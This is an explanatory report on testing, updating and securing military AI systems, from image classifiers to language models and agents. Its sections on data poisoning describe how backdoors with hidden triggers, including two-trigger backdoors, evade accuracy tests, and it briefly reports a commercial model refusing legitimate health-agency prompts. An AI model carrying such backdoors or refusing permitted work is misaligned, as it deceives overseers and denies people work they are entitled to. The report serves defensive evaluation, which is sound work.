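Testers need fewer images to show that a new version is better than the old one if they run both on the same set. In the earlier vehicle example, an update raised accuracy from 90% to 93% on 1,000 images by correcting 60 mistakes and introducing 30. On the other 910 images, the versions were both right or both wrong, so these don't help to show which is better. McNemar's test uses only the 90 images on which they differ. If b is the number of cases fixed and c the number broken, the statistic is

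(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10

If the two versions were equally good, a difference this large would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time (p ≈ 0.002). If the testers had used a separate set of 1,000 images for each version, the same accuracies would have given a p of about 0.016. They would have needed about 1,700 images per version to get equally strong evidence.

Testing both versions on the same images also reduces labelling. If the model only has to decide whether an object is a target, exactly one version is right wherever the two disagree, so people need to label only the 90 disagreements to find out which version is better. However, this won't reveal targets that both versions missed.

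The test counts every image equally. On medical vehicles alone, the updated model corrected none of the old model's errors and misclassified 30 images that the old model had classified correctly, which gives a statistic of 30 in the old model's favor. Testers could detect this decline because the test set held 50 images of medical vehicles. With only five, the same fall from 90% to 30% would add about three errors, and three changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four.

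Rare errors may not appear in a test set at all. If a model makes a particular grave mistake once in 10,000 images, a set of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. Even a significant average improvement is not evidence that an update is safe around ambulances or hospitals, so testers have to collect or stage those cases on purpose.

Checking many classes separately makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent classes and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, there is a 64% chance that at least one class will appear to have got worse, even if nothing has changed. An apparent drop is a reason to collect more images of that class. If mistakes on it could kill people, the programme office should hold back the update until testers have collected those images.

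### When a test set wears out

A regression library can contain old cases because its purpose is to check that the updated model still handles what earlier versions got right. An independent test dataset has to resemble current conditions, and it becomes outdated for the same reasons as training data. MIT Lincoln Laboratory advises testers to revise the mix of images when their understanding of the threat changes. They may also have to correct old labels.

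Replacing the images makes scores from different years hard to compare. Suppose last year's version scored 92% on last year's images and the new version scores 85% on this year's. If last year's version scores only 78% on this year's images, the new version performs better on them, despite its lower score. Testers should therefore run both versions on both sets whenever they change the images.

A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if the developers never see the images. They submit a version, learn its score, and keep the change only if the score rose. Some changes raise the score by luck on those particular images, and as these accumulate over many rounds, the model comes to fit the test set.

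When 20 candidate models that all have a true accuracy of 80% are tested on 400 images, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 83.7% on average. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) measures this effect by choosing one model by its test score and another by its score on separate validation data, then comparing their test scores. In this example, the difference would average 3.7 points. Successive versions of one model share many of their errors, so the real difference would usually be smaller.

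A false improvement can do lasting damage because it becomes the baseline for the next update, as *AutoLR* (2026) points out for systems that recommend products or videos. Small losses can add up in the same way. A weekly test will rarely detect a drop of half a percentage point in recall, but 20 such drops would take recall from 90% to 80%. Testers can catch the accumulated loss by also comparing each new version with a fixed older one, such as the last to go through full trials.

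It is uncertain how much harm reusing a test set does in practice. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites a 2019 study of Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit models to the same public test set. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting. That is only partly reassuring for a navy, because theory suggests that reuse does less harm when a model has many classes, and a mine detector has only two. Its test set may also be small.

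The safest remedy is a new test set for every evaluation. If that costs too much, MIT Lincoln Laboratory suggests varying the selection of images and having testers run the delivered model themselves, so that the images stay hidden.

Another approach is to limit what developers learn from each test. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, describe reporting results only in coarse steps and applying a stricter standard that allows for every modification the developer might submit. The simplest report is "pass" or "fail". Over 52 weekly tests, a developer who reacts to each result could submit any of about 2<sup>52</sup> different versions, depending on the earlier results. To be 95% sure that no version with a failure rate of 1% or more passes at any time in the year, testers need

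2<sup>52</sup> × 0.99<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05

This gives about 3,900 cases, a quarter of the 15,548 needed for fresh weekly tests. The guarantee is also stronger, because it covers the whole year at once instead of leaving a 5% risk for each bad version.

Even a version that fails on only one case in 1,000 would almost never get through 3,900 cases without a failure, so testers would have to allow some failures and use an even larger set. Feng and colleagues also found the standard correction too strict when most updates are improvements or closely resemble each other, and they developed less strict ones. None of these corrections helps if the images no longer represent the sea where the drone is working.

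### How much to retest after a small change

Testing every update in full would be wasteful if most change little. The National Academies committee, drawing on experience with Maven, expected the amount of testing to depend on the scope of the update and thought later versions would usually need less. For systems whose failure could endanger a mission or people, it still wanted an operational test before any substantive update went into service.

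Deciding what counts as a small change is difficult. In ordinary software, engineers can separate critical code from the rest. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends this because changes to the noncritical part then need only limited tests. This separation works for a map display that runs beside the model, but not inside a neural network, where the same weights affect the output for many classes.

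A small change in weights can also produce a large change in behaviour. Suppose fine-tuning moves each of a million weights by 0.00001, and a contact's score changes by 0.1 for each unit a weight moves. If the effects have random signs, they nearly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.001. If they all have the same sign, the score moves by 1, which can raise the estimated chance of a mine from 50% to 73% when scores are measured in log-odds. Training tends to give the effects the same sign because it chooses changes that move the scores of the new images, and the scores of contacts that resemble those images move with them.

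It is better to measure the change in behaviour directly, by running the old and new versions on recent unlabelled images and counting how often they disagree. If they disagree on only one image in 1,000, a person can probably look at every disagreement. But if ambulances also make up one image in 1,000, the new version could be getting every one of them wrong. Rare classes therefore need a separate check after every update, however small the update seems.

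Some earlier evidence remains valid after an update. For example, new weights don't affect whether a drone's hull is watertight. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Bate, 2014) proposes giving each piece of evidence a version number and recording the exact inputs that produced it. A program can then find every test result that depended on the old weights.

*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy et al., 2025) distinguishes checks that take few resources to repeat from those that take many, such as tests in a physical environment. It makes sense to rerun the less demanding checks after every update and to analyze whether earlier results still hold only for the more demanding ones. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) suggests collecting the evidence on safety, security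 and performance in one structured argument, partly to avoid repeating tests.

Trial results from the previous version are hard to reuse for an updated model. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns that uncertainty about the effect of a change often outweighs the information in the old data. Pooling old and new results without accounting for this uncertainty makes the conclusion look more certain than it is.

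A compromise is to give old results less weight than new ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) does this for self-driving vehicles that move to a new environment, when there are good but uncertain reasons to think the new one is no worse than the old. In a much simplified version, testers might count each of 1,000 clean trials of the old model as a fifth of a trial. The old trials would then count as 200, and 99 new clean trials would bring the total to 299. But testers have to choose the weight by judgement, and the old trials can't confirm that choice. A navy that sends a retrained model to a new sea has changed both the software and the environment, so it should give the old trials very little weight.

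### Silent running, limited release and rollback

In silent running, the new version processes the same images as the old one, but crews see only the old version's output. Testers can then compare the two versions on current images without risk to the mission. For mine hunting, they can run the new version ashore on images copied from the drone after each search, so the drone doesn't need a computer that can run both versions. Divers can then inspect the contacts on which the versions disagree.

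Crews never see the new version's output during silent running, so testers can't learn how crews will react to it. The comparison is also unfair if the old version controls the sensor. When a drone flies closer to the objects the old version marks, the new version gets sharp pictures of those objects but only distant pictures of the ones it would have marked. On an attack drone, testers can see which vehicle the new version would have selected, but not whether it could have steered the drone to that vehicle.

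A limited release gives the new version to a few crews first. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems recommends this kind of phased introduction. Suppose a navy installs an update on five of its 90 drones and flies each one on ten missions. A fault that spoils one mission in 100 has only about a 40% chance of appearing in those 50 missions. The limited release is still worthwhile, because faults that occur more often will probably show up before they reach the other 85 drones. The navy should fly some of the missions over difficult waters. It should also run some drones with the old version in the same area, so that it doesn't blame the update for problems caused by bad weather.

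If the update turns out to be faulty, the crews can roll back to the old version. They need its alarm threshold and supporting software as well as its weights, and someone should rehearse the switch beforehand. It also helps to agree in advance on what would trigger a rollback. For example, the navy might go back if fewer than half of 50 inspected alarms are real. Otherwise, officers may spend days arguing about whether the results are bad enough.

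Sometimes the old version is no longer safe either. If the navy updated its software because a new type of mine had appeared, the drones won't recognise that mine after a rollback, and crews may have to search without relying on the software. A drone that is out of contact can't receive the order to roll back, so it can switch only if it already carries both versions and a rule for choosing between them. Rollback also doesn't correct searches already completed with the faulty version, so the navy needs records of which areas to search again.

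### Whether operational testing can be continuous

In 2023 the National Academies committee found that the US Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. The Pentagon's operational test office had not published formal guidance on AI testing, and the boundary between developmental and operational testing was unclear. The two 2025 guidebooks fill part of this gap, but they come from the office for developmental testing. The February guidebook noted that there were still no published procedures for formally accrediting machine-learning models.

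Testers also disagree about how often operational tests should take place. In the slides *Test Design Policies and Practices*, Beyrodt (2023), a test design director, states that continuous operational testing of a system with AI "is not executable". Beyrodt instead places operational tests at initial delivery and regression tests in later rounds, without giving a reason. The arithmetic supports this position, since the 15,548 trials a year for weekly updates come to 43 a day, including weekends, and the vehicles and crews have other work to do.

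The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems nevertheless recommends continuous testing, on the grounds that complete testing before release is often impossible and many of the most serious failures are very rare. It proposes simulation, automated tests throughout development, and monitoring after delivery. It also acknowledges that contracts may not provide for continuous testing, that current policy doesn't always support it, and that it becomes harder as systems grow.

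These positions conflict less than they seem to, because much of the guidebook's continuous testing runs on computers, while Beyrodt writes about operational tests. A programme could run automated tests on every version and hold trials with crews every three months. Kapusta and colleagues also call for revalidation after particular events, which might include a new sensor, a move to another sea or a new target class.

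Most versions would then enter service without a full operational trial of their own. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems accepts that evaluations will have to apply beyond the versions tested, because developers keep retraining the models. Testers could justify this by pointing to the update process's record, but that record grows slowly. If 12 updates in a row pass full trials, testers can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 22% of updates would fail one, and at one trial every three months, those 12 trials take three years. Until the record is much longer, versions that have had only automated tests should go to a few crews first, with the old version ready to restore.

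## Attacks through the training data and the update channel

Data poisoning means tampering with training or test data to make a model behave wrongly. Each round of retraining gives an opponent another chance to do it, and tests like those described above may not reveal the faulty behavior.

Suppose each update has a 2% chance that poisoned data gets past the developers. With six updates a year, the chance of at least one poisoned update is 1 − 0.98<sup>6</sup>, or about 11%. With weekly updates, it is about 65%. The 2% is invented, and it might be lower for a small weekly batch. But if developers retrain on their whole archive, false examples that get through once will stay in the training data for every later version until someone removes them. The opponent can also adjust its methods between updates after seeing which of its vehicles the other side strikes.

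### Three ways in

An enemy can corrupt training data by staging scenes for the other side's sensors. A decoy that fools a model that is never retrained may waste one missile, but if an analyst labels the decoy as a real launcher and the image is used for training, it can mislead later versions too. The National Academies chapter on technical risks notes that camouflage and deception can poison both images and labels even if an air force's networks are secure. The method is unreliable because the enemy doesn't choose which scenes the developers collect or how people label them. It works best where the labels come from strike reports, since a pilot may report a wrecked decoy as a tank.

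Someone with access to stored data, such as an employee of a labelling contractor or an outsider who has broken into the archive, can change the images or their labels directly. Developers also use public data that no military controls, for example when they start from a general vision model trained on ordinary photographs. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance the US National Security Agency issued with the FBI and allied agencies, warns that an attacker could gain enough control over one public image collection to poison it for as little as $60. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* points out that mixing military intelligence with commercial and open-source data also increases a system's exposure.

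The third route is to tamper with a supplier's model or with the finished update, which can work even if the training data is clean. Project AMMO's models pass through several companies, which gives an attacker several places to alter one. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the security firm Wiz got into other customers' private models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. The weaknesses the researchers found could have let an attacker start changing those models.

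### Lower accuracy or a hidden trigger

Some poisoning lowers a model's overall performance. If someone swaps enough of the labels on mines and rocks, the retrained model will confuse the two, and testing it on an independent dataset should reveal the problem. The test works only if its own data is clean. If the developers took their training and test images from the same flights over a field of decoys, both sets may label the decoys as launchers, and the test will count the model's mistakes as correct answers.

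A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in its input. The model then gives the answer the attacker wants. The trigger can also be a physical object. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, lists T-shirts, stickers and exercise balls among the objects researchers have used.

*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) shows why ordinary accuracy tests miss backdoors. Researchers added 500 poisoned images to the training data for face recognition models. The models identified 98.34% of ordinary faces correctly, but gave the attacker's chosen answer 99.19% of the time when the trigger was present. The researchers also built backdoors that needed two triggers at once. These worked in more than 99% of cases with both triggers present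 and in 1.2% or fewer with only one, so a tester who tried just one trigger would probably notice nothing.

If a share π of the test images contains the trigger, the measured accuracy is

accuracy = (1 − π) a<sub>clean</sub> + π a<sub>trigger</sub>

Suppose a model is right on 98% of clean images and 1% of triggered ones. If one test image in 10,000 contains the trigger, test accuracy falls by about a hundredth of a percentage point. More trials of the same kind don't solve this. A model that has passed 299 in a row can still fail almost every time against an enemy who knows the trigger. The National Academies committee considered it impossible in practice to test every potential trigger.

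Some models develop similar weaknesses without an attacker. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans and give the example of a model that learned to associate cows with grass. An enemy who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it like a planted trigger, so a backdoor in a fielded model would not by itself prove sabotage.

### How few poisoned examples are enough

The best evidence on how much poisoned data a backdoor requires comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by researchers mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They mixed in 100, 250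 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing some ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of every size tested produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. A hundred documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would control a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would mean about 155,000 documents of the same length.

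A second experiment is closer to what happens in an update. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model so that it would refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000. This casts doubt on the NSA's recommendation to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples. Further training on clean data alone may work better, since in another of the study's experiments it slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

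The study's main lesson for military developers is that a large archive does not by itself protect a model from poisoning. It did not show that 250 documents could sabotage a military system. The researchers placed the poisoned documents in the training data themselves, and did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that companies normally give a model before release. The backdoors made models write gibberish or change language, which is much simpler than leaving one brigade out of intelligence summaries. Teaching a model to do that might take more examples. The study also covered only text, so the figure of 250 can't be assumed to apply to sonar or drone images.

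### Poisoning a model that is retrained repeatedly

Research on continual learning, in which a model learns from successive batches of data, deals more directly with repeated updates. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) presents an attack on models whose developers keep no examples from earlier batches ("exemplar-free"). The attacker needs access to only one batch of data and does not need access to the trained model. The paper also points out that most standard defences assume that only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned, which may not be true of a single batch.

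The earlier example of 49,500 old sonar images and 500 new ones shows the difference. Suppose 200 of the new images are poisoned.

| Training method | Images used | Share poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining on all images | 50,000 | 0.4% |
| Fine-tuning on new images and some old ones | 2,500 | 8% |
| Training on new images alone | 500 | 40% |

A filter that looks for unusual images might work in the first case, but in the last, the poisoned images are so common that the filter may treat them as normal. Full retraining is therefore easier to defend against poisoning that lowers accuracy, although Souly and colleagues' results suggest that diluting the poisoned images would do less to stop a backdoor.

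*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) models an attacker who can poison some number of updates, with a limit on how much the data can change each time. Within these limits, the attacker can push the data in one direction or make them noisier. Pushing in one direction could be worse over time. If the effects of 25 updates simply add up, 25 pushes of one unit in the same direction move the model 25 units, while pushes in random directions typically move it only about five. The paper assumes the attacker knows the current model and its data. Few opponents of a navy would know that much, so this is close to the worst case.

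### What is known about military systems

There is no public record of anyone poisoning a military model in service. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes four main cases, involving a Microsoft chatbot, public web datasets, a pro-Russian network of websites and a medical dosing study. None involves a military system. Reese and colleagues, reporting on a multi-year programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, write that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". The programme's researchers also scanned models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems.

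The absence of known cases is only weak evidence of safety. A military that found a poisoned model would have good reason to keep quiet, and so would the attacker. Governments also have a motive to poison their opponents' models. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, an article from West Point's Lieber Institute, argues that the United States should covertly poison its opponents' military AI, though it documents no such operation.

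These attacks may also be harder than laboratory results suggest. The National Academies committee found in 2023 that the attacks in the research literature assumed unimpeded access to the model, which the Air Force's ordinary security would probably prevent. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) examined attacks that hide objects from military AI and judged many infeasible, partly because the attacker would need to know too much. That study concerned attempts to fool a finished model, not poisoning. Neither finding fully covers staged scenes, which require no access to the model.

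DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is building a team under its *SABER* programme to test AI-enabled ground and air vehicles by attacking them. The vehicles could enter service within one to three years. The team's methods may include data poisoning, physical patterns that mislead a model, and electronic warfare. DARPA says that nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings and that the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". In February 2026 it announced contracts of $3.9 million for BAE Systems and $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin, according to Military and Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The programme excludes language models, so its results will be of little use for judging systems that summarise intelligence. DARPA has not published any results yet.

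### Records and signatures

A provenance record shows where each image came from and who has changed it since. The NSA recommends a digitally signed database that allows additions but no unrecorded changes, with each revision signed by the person who made it. If the database fails its security check before a training run, the developers should stop the run and audit the data. The record makes it much harder to change labels without leaving a trace. It also limits the damage from a discovered attack, because developers can find and remove everything else from the same source.

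A provenance record doesn't show whether a scene was real. If a navy's own drone films a decoy and an honest analyst mislabels it, the record will show nothing irregular.

Digital signatures can also protect the update. A plain checksum detects accidental damage, but an attacker who can replace the file may be able to replace the checksum too. To sign the file, the developer uses a secret key to compute a code from it, and the drone checks the code with a matching public key. The check fails if even one weight has changed. Ideally, government testers would add their own signature after testing, and the drone would accept only files with both signatures.

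A signature doesn't help if the attacker altered the model before anyone signed it. The NSA therefore advises buyers to ask suppliers to certify that their models contain no known compromised data. The certification is useful, mainly because it makes the supplier check, but it can't cover poisoning that nobody has discovered.

### Checking the data and the model

Developers can quarantine new data, keeping it out of training until someone has checked it. The NSA recommends software that removes statistical outliers before every training run. A military developer should be wary of deleting them automatically, because the first pictures of a new launcher are outliers too. It is safer to have a person compare such images with evidence from another sensor.

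Another check is to train one version of the model with the new batch and one without it, then compare them. Yan and colleagues found that different random starting weights alone cause many disagreements, which could easily hide the effect of a few poisoned images. Developers should therefore start both versions from the same weights and show them the shared images in the same order. The versions should still differ, because the new data is meant to change the model, so a person has to look at the disagreements and decide whether they are improvements.

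Trusted reference data makes this easier. It consists of images whose ground truth the military established itself, such as pictures of its own vehicles and of dummy mines on a test range, and it is stored where contractors can't change it. A sudden drop in performance on these images is a good reason to hold back an update. But the set can't include the enemy's newest equipment, and it won't contain a trigger that nobody knows about.

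Software can also examine a finished model for backdoors. One method, trigger inversion, works backwards from the model's answers to find a pattern that would reliably change them. In one round of the IARPA programme, the four best detectors perfectly separated clean language models from models with backdoors. In a further test on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, a detector did about as well as guessing in the worst case. Detectors in an earlier round, on smaller models, lost very little accuracy in a similar test. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be sure that the model is clean, so it is probably better to discard a suspect model than to repair it. Rolling back to an older version helps only if that version predates the poisoning.

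Poisoning is also hard to distinguish from drift. The NSA suggests that slow changes in performance are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. This rule may suit an office network, but it is unreliable for armed forces. Moving a system to another sea can abruptly reduce its performance without any attack, and Hershkovitz warns that attackers can make the damage build up slowly so that it looks like drift.

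### Fast updates leave less time to inspect

Most of these checks take time, especially waiting for a second sensor to confirm what an image shows. The National Academies committee similarly observed that separating training data from operational networks makes attacks harder but also hinders updating models in near real time with data from the field.

In the earlier mine-hunting example, each day of age in the data added 0.1 unnecessary dives a day, so quarantining new images for 14 days adds 1.4 dives a day, or 84 over a 60-day interval between updates. If a poisoned update would do as much harm as 2,000 unnecessary dives, the quarantine is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of poisoning by at least 4.2 percentage points per update. It may not achieve that for a model that merely sorts images for an analyst, but a poisoned update to an attack drone could do far more harm, so even a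 small reduction in risk could justify the wait.

The delay also does more harm in an emergency. Suppliers retrained Maven's models overnight in early 2022, and a two-week quarantine would have lasted for much of the time that Kyiv was under threat. A programme office could instead release urgent updates without the quarantine if they use only new data from sources that an enemy would find hard to influence, and give them to a few crews first. Other new data would wait for the full check. The office should agree on these rules in advance, because an enemy can create an emergency by changing its camouflage just before an offensive.

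## Replacing the large language models in military systems

When a new version of a commercial language model performs worse, a military user can rarely inspect the training data and retrain the model, because the supplier controls the data and the weights and replaces the whole model at once. By contrast, the developer of a mine detector that gets worse after retraining can look at the new images and train it again.

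A lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon has produced an unusually detailed public account of how a military language model is replaced. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that neither side disputed. Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software, so it trains a new model to replace the old one. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the new model's security and behaviour. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with earlier baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these evaluations. After deployment, the model's weights stay fixed, and Anthropic can't alter it or read the Pentagon's prompts.

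This arrangement protects secrets but makes faults harder to trace. Anthropic knows what it changed in training but can't see which requests now go wrong, while the Pentagon sees the bad answers without knowing what caused them.

A language model's answers also depend on more than its weights. In the formula y = f<sub>θ</sub>(x), a mine detector's input x is an image. A language model's input includes the developers' standing instructions, the user's question, documents retrieved by a search program, and results from tools such as a map or database. Editing the instructions or adding a database can change the answers while the weights θ stay the same. Developers can therefore make some repairs in minutes by rewording an instruction, but a programme that tests the model only when its weights change will miss many changes in behaviour.

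The tasks are also open-ended. Whether a contact is a mine has one right answer, but two good summaries of the same intercepted call can differ in nearly every word. Testers therefore have to decide in advance which facts a summary must contain and which mistakes would make it unacceptable.

### How much behaviour changes between versions

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared three successive OpenAI models on 900 public test questions. They asked each model every question 50 times, keeping the requests otherwise identical. They counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse if the share of correct answers changed between models by at least 20 percentage points and by more than chance would explain.

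| Change of model | Test | Average score, in points | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
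| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

GPT-5.5 had a higher average score than GPT-5.4 on all three tests, but it was reliably worse on 5% to 8% of the questions. When Xu and Wu randomly shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, they found no reliable changes, so these losses are not noise.

Repeating each test question matters because a language model can answer it differently each time. Suppose the old version of a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time and the new version 75%. Testers who ask each version once will see the old one right and the new one wrong only about 24% of the time. They will see the same result 16% of the time if both versions answer correctly 80% of the time. If they ask each version 50 times, they can expect about 48 correct answers from the old one and 38 from the new one, a gap that would appear less than 1% of the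 time if the versions were equally accurate.

Sol's drop in following instructions came almost entirely from formatting. Its score fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring, but by 0.04 points under looser scoring that allows small differences in layout. An analyst reading the answers might not notice the change, but a program that copies coordinates from a fixed line could stop working.

The same swap can also affect two prompts differently. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge how relevant a document is to a search. When Gemini 3.5 replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, the regression rate was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. Going back to an older model can also cause regressions, so a rollback needs its own test. Upgrading from Llama 3 to 3.1 had a regression rate of 6.7%, but returning to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the judgments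 that 3.1 had got right.

These were civilian tasks with known answers, so the percentages may not apply to intelligence work. But a new model will probably do better on some cases and worse on others there too, as Yan and colleagues found with image classifiers. Testers also can't check only the cases most likely to get worse, because *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* found no dependable way to identify them.

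### What to check after a swap

Civilian developers often change models late and with little testing. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) traced how open-source projects responded when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model. An estimated 82% of the migrations came after the shutdown date. Only 4.5% of the developers' notes on their changes mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite, though some may have tested without saying so.

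In about 8% of the genuine migrations, the application hid the failure. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A military program that displayed "no threats found" whenever its model failed to reply would be far more dangerous. A first check is to disconnect the model and see what appears on the analyst's screen.

Prompts written for the old model need to be tested on its replacement. The new model may reject a setting that the old one accepted, or leave out doubts when instructed to "be brief". Testers should run the existing prompts first, then rerun the whole set after developers adjust them, since a new wording that fixes one task can worsen results on another.

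A replacement model may also refuse different requests. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked to fix this, according to the California court. Testers can keep a set of legitimate requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as questions about how a disease spreads, and count the refusals. The set should also include requests the model should refuse. A replacement that refuses less often may also be more likely to name a target when the documents don't support one.

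Small errors add up in agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out a series of steps. If a task takes 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes 82% of tasks without an error. At 98% per step, it completes 67%. A test of single answers might not detect that one-point drop, so testers should run whole tasks and record which tools the model used and in what order.

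Users' habits also need review when a language model is replaced, because an analyst who has learned to check the old model's summaries for wrong dates may not think to check the new model's for wrong place names. The old summaries stay in the files, where the new model may use them as sources.

Grading takes the most time. Running 200 saved tasks 50 times each produces 10,000 answers, which ten people would need about two weeks to read at five minutes an answer. Software can check the format, citations and tool calls in every answer, and people can read a sample. Testers can also use a language model as a grader, but the relevance study found regressions in this kind of grading, so they should keep the same grader when comparing two versions.

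### Testing agents for command and control

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project in which AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices to see how much confidence in such systems those practices can justify. It finds that agents weaken all eight assumptions on which the practices rest, including that behaviour is repeatable and that test evidence stays current.

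An agent that keeps notes between sessions changes somewhat from week to week, even if nobody changes its model. It may also choose its own sources, or pass work to another agent that someone added after the tests. Good test results may then be weak evidence of how the agent will behave in service.

Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can't currently support a broad claim, such as that an agent is safe for battle management, but could support narrower ones if the methods mature. One is that the agent works within a defined mission, such as planning supply routes in one region from three named databases. Testers would judge all the steps the agent takes as well as its answer, because an agent can recommend the right bridge without having opened the latest flood report. They would also measure how much its behaviour varies when it repeats a task.

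Another proposal is to have software enforce limits while the agent runs, which looks especially useful for a force that changes models often. If a separate program blocks every order that an officer hasn't approved, the block doesn't depend on which supplier's model is running. Testers would still have to check that the program recognises the new model's commands, but they wouldn't have to rely on the model to stay within the limits.

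Some evidence can be gathered only once an agent is in service, so Richard and colleagues treat the decision to field it as a continuing one. They recommend releasing it in stages, monitoring its behaviour and measuring a new baseline as the agent changes. Where testers can't produce the evidence, a named person should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty, and the approval should expire under set conditions, for example after 90 days or when the agent gets a new tool. The study does not assess ways to test whether officers can supervise agents effectively, which matters a great deal if a force relies on their approval as a safeguard.

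### The 30-day criterion

US policy leaves little time for such tests. In the Department of War memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the chief digital and AI office to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. He made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. As written, the criterion concerns how quickly a new model can reach the forces and does not oblige every unit to switch. A presidential memorandum in June went further and required new models to be deployed within a month, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

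Hegseth argues that the Pentagon can't work with models that are "months or years old". A 30-day delay does leave users one release behind for a third of the time if a supplier releases a model every 90 days. Bringing a new supplier onto secret networks used to take 18 months or more, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. An 18-month delay on every release would leave users six releases behind. Newer suppliers say the process now takes less than three months.

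At a hearing in Anthropic's case in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that AI in three months' time "will be totally different from the AI of today" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

But installing a newer model does not always fix the main problem. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official said this was because GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, lacked agents and a connection to email.

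Kane and Chaudhry welcome the removal of old barriers but oppose compressing evaluation into 30 days. They argue that operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped and then work around it, so rushed testing defeats the purpose of rapid deployment. They also point out that the number of suppliers cleared for the most highly classified networks rose from one to eight in May without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. If only four of the eight each released a new model every 90 days, testers would face a new evaluation about every three weeks.

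The January memorandum adds to this pressure. It lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and it creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be true of a model that drafts supply requests, but it is much harder to defend for one that helps choose targets.

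Experience so far suggests that 30 days is ambitious. In June, ChatGPT was due on GenAI.mil in early July (Kelley and Konkel, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*, 2026), but it arrived on 31 August (Military Times, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*, 2026). Preparing a model for the platform involves security testing with two defence agencies. Later versions may arrive faster, since this was ChatGPT's first installation on the platform.

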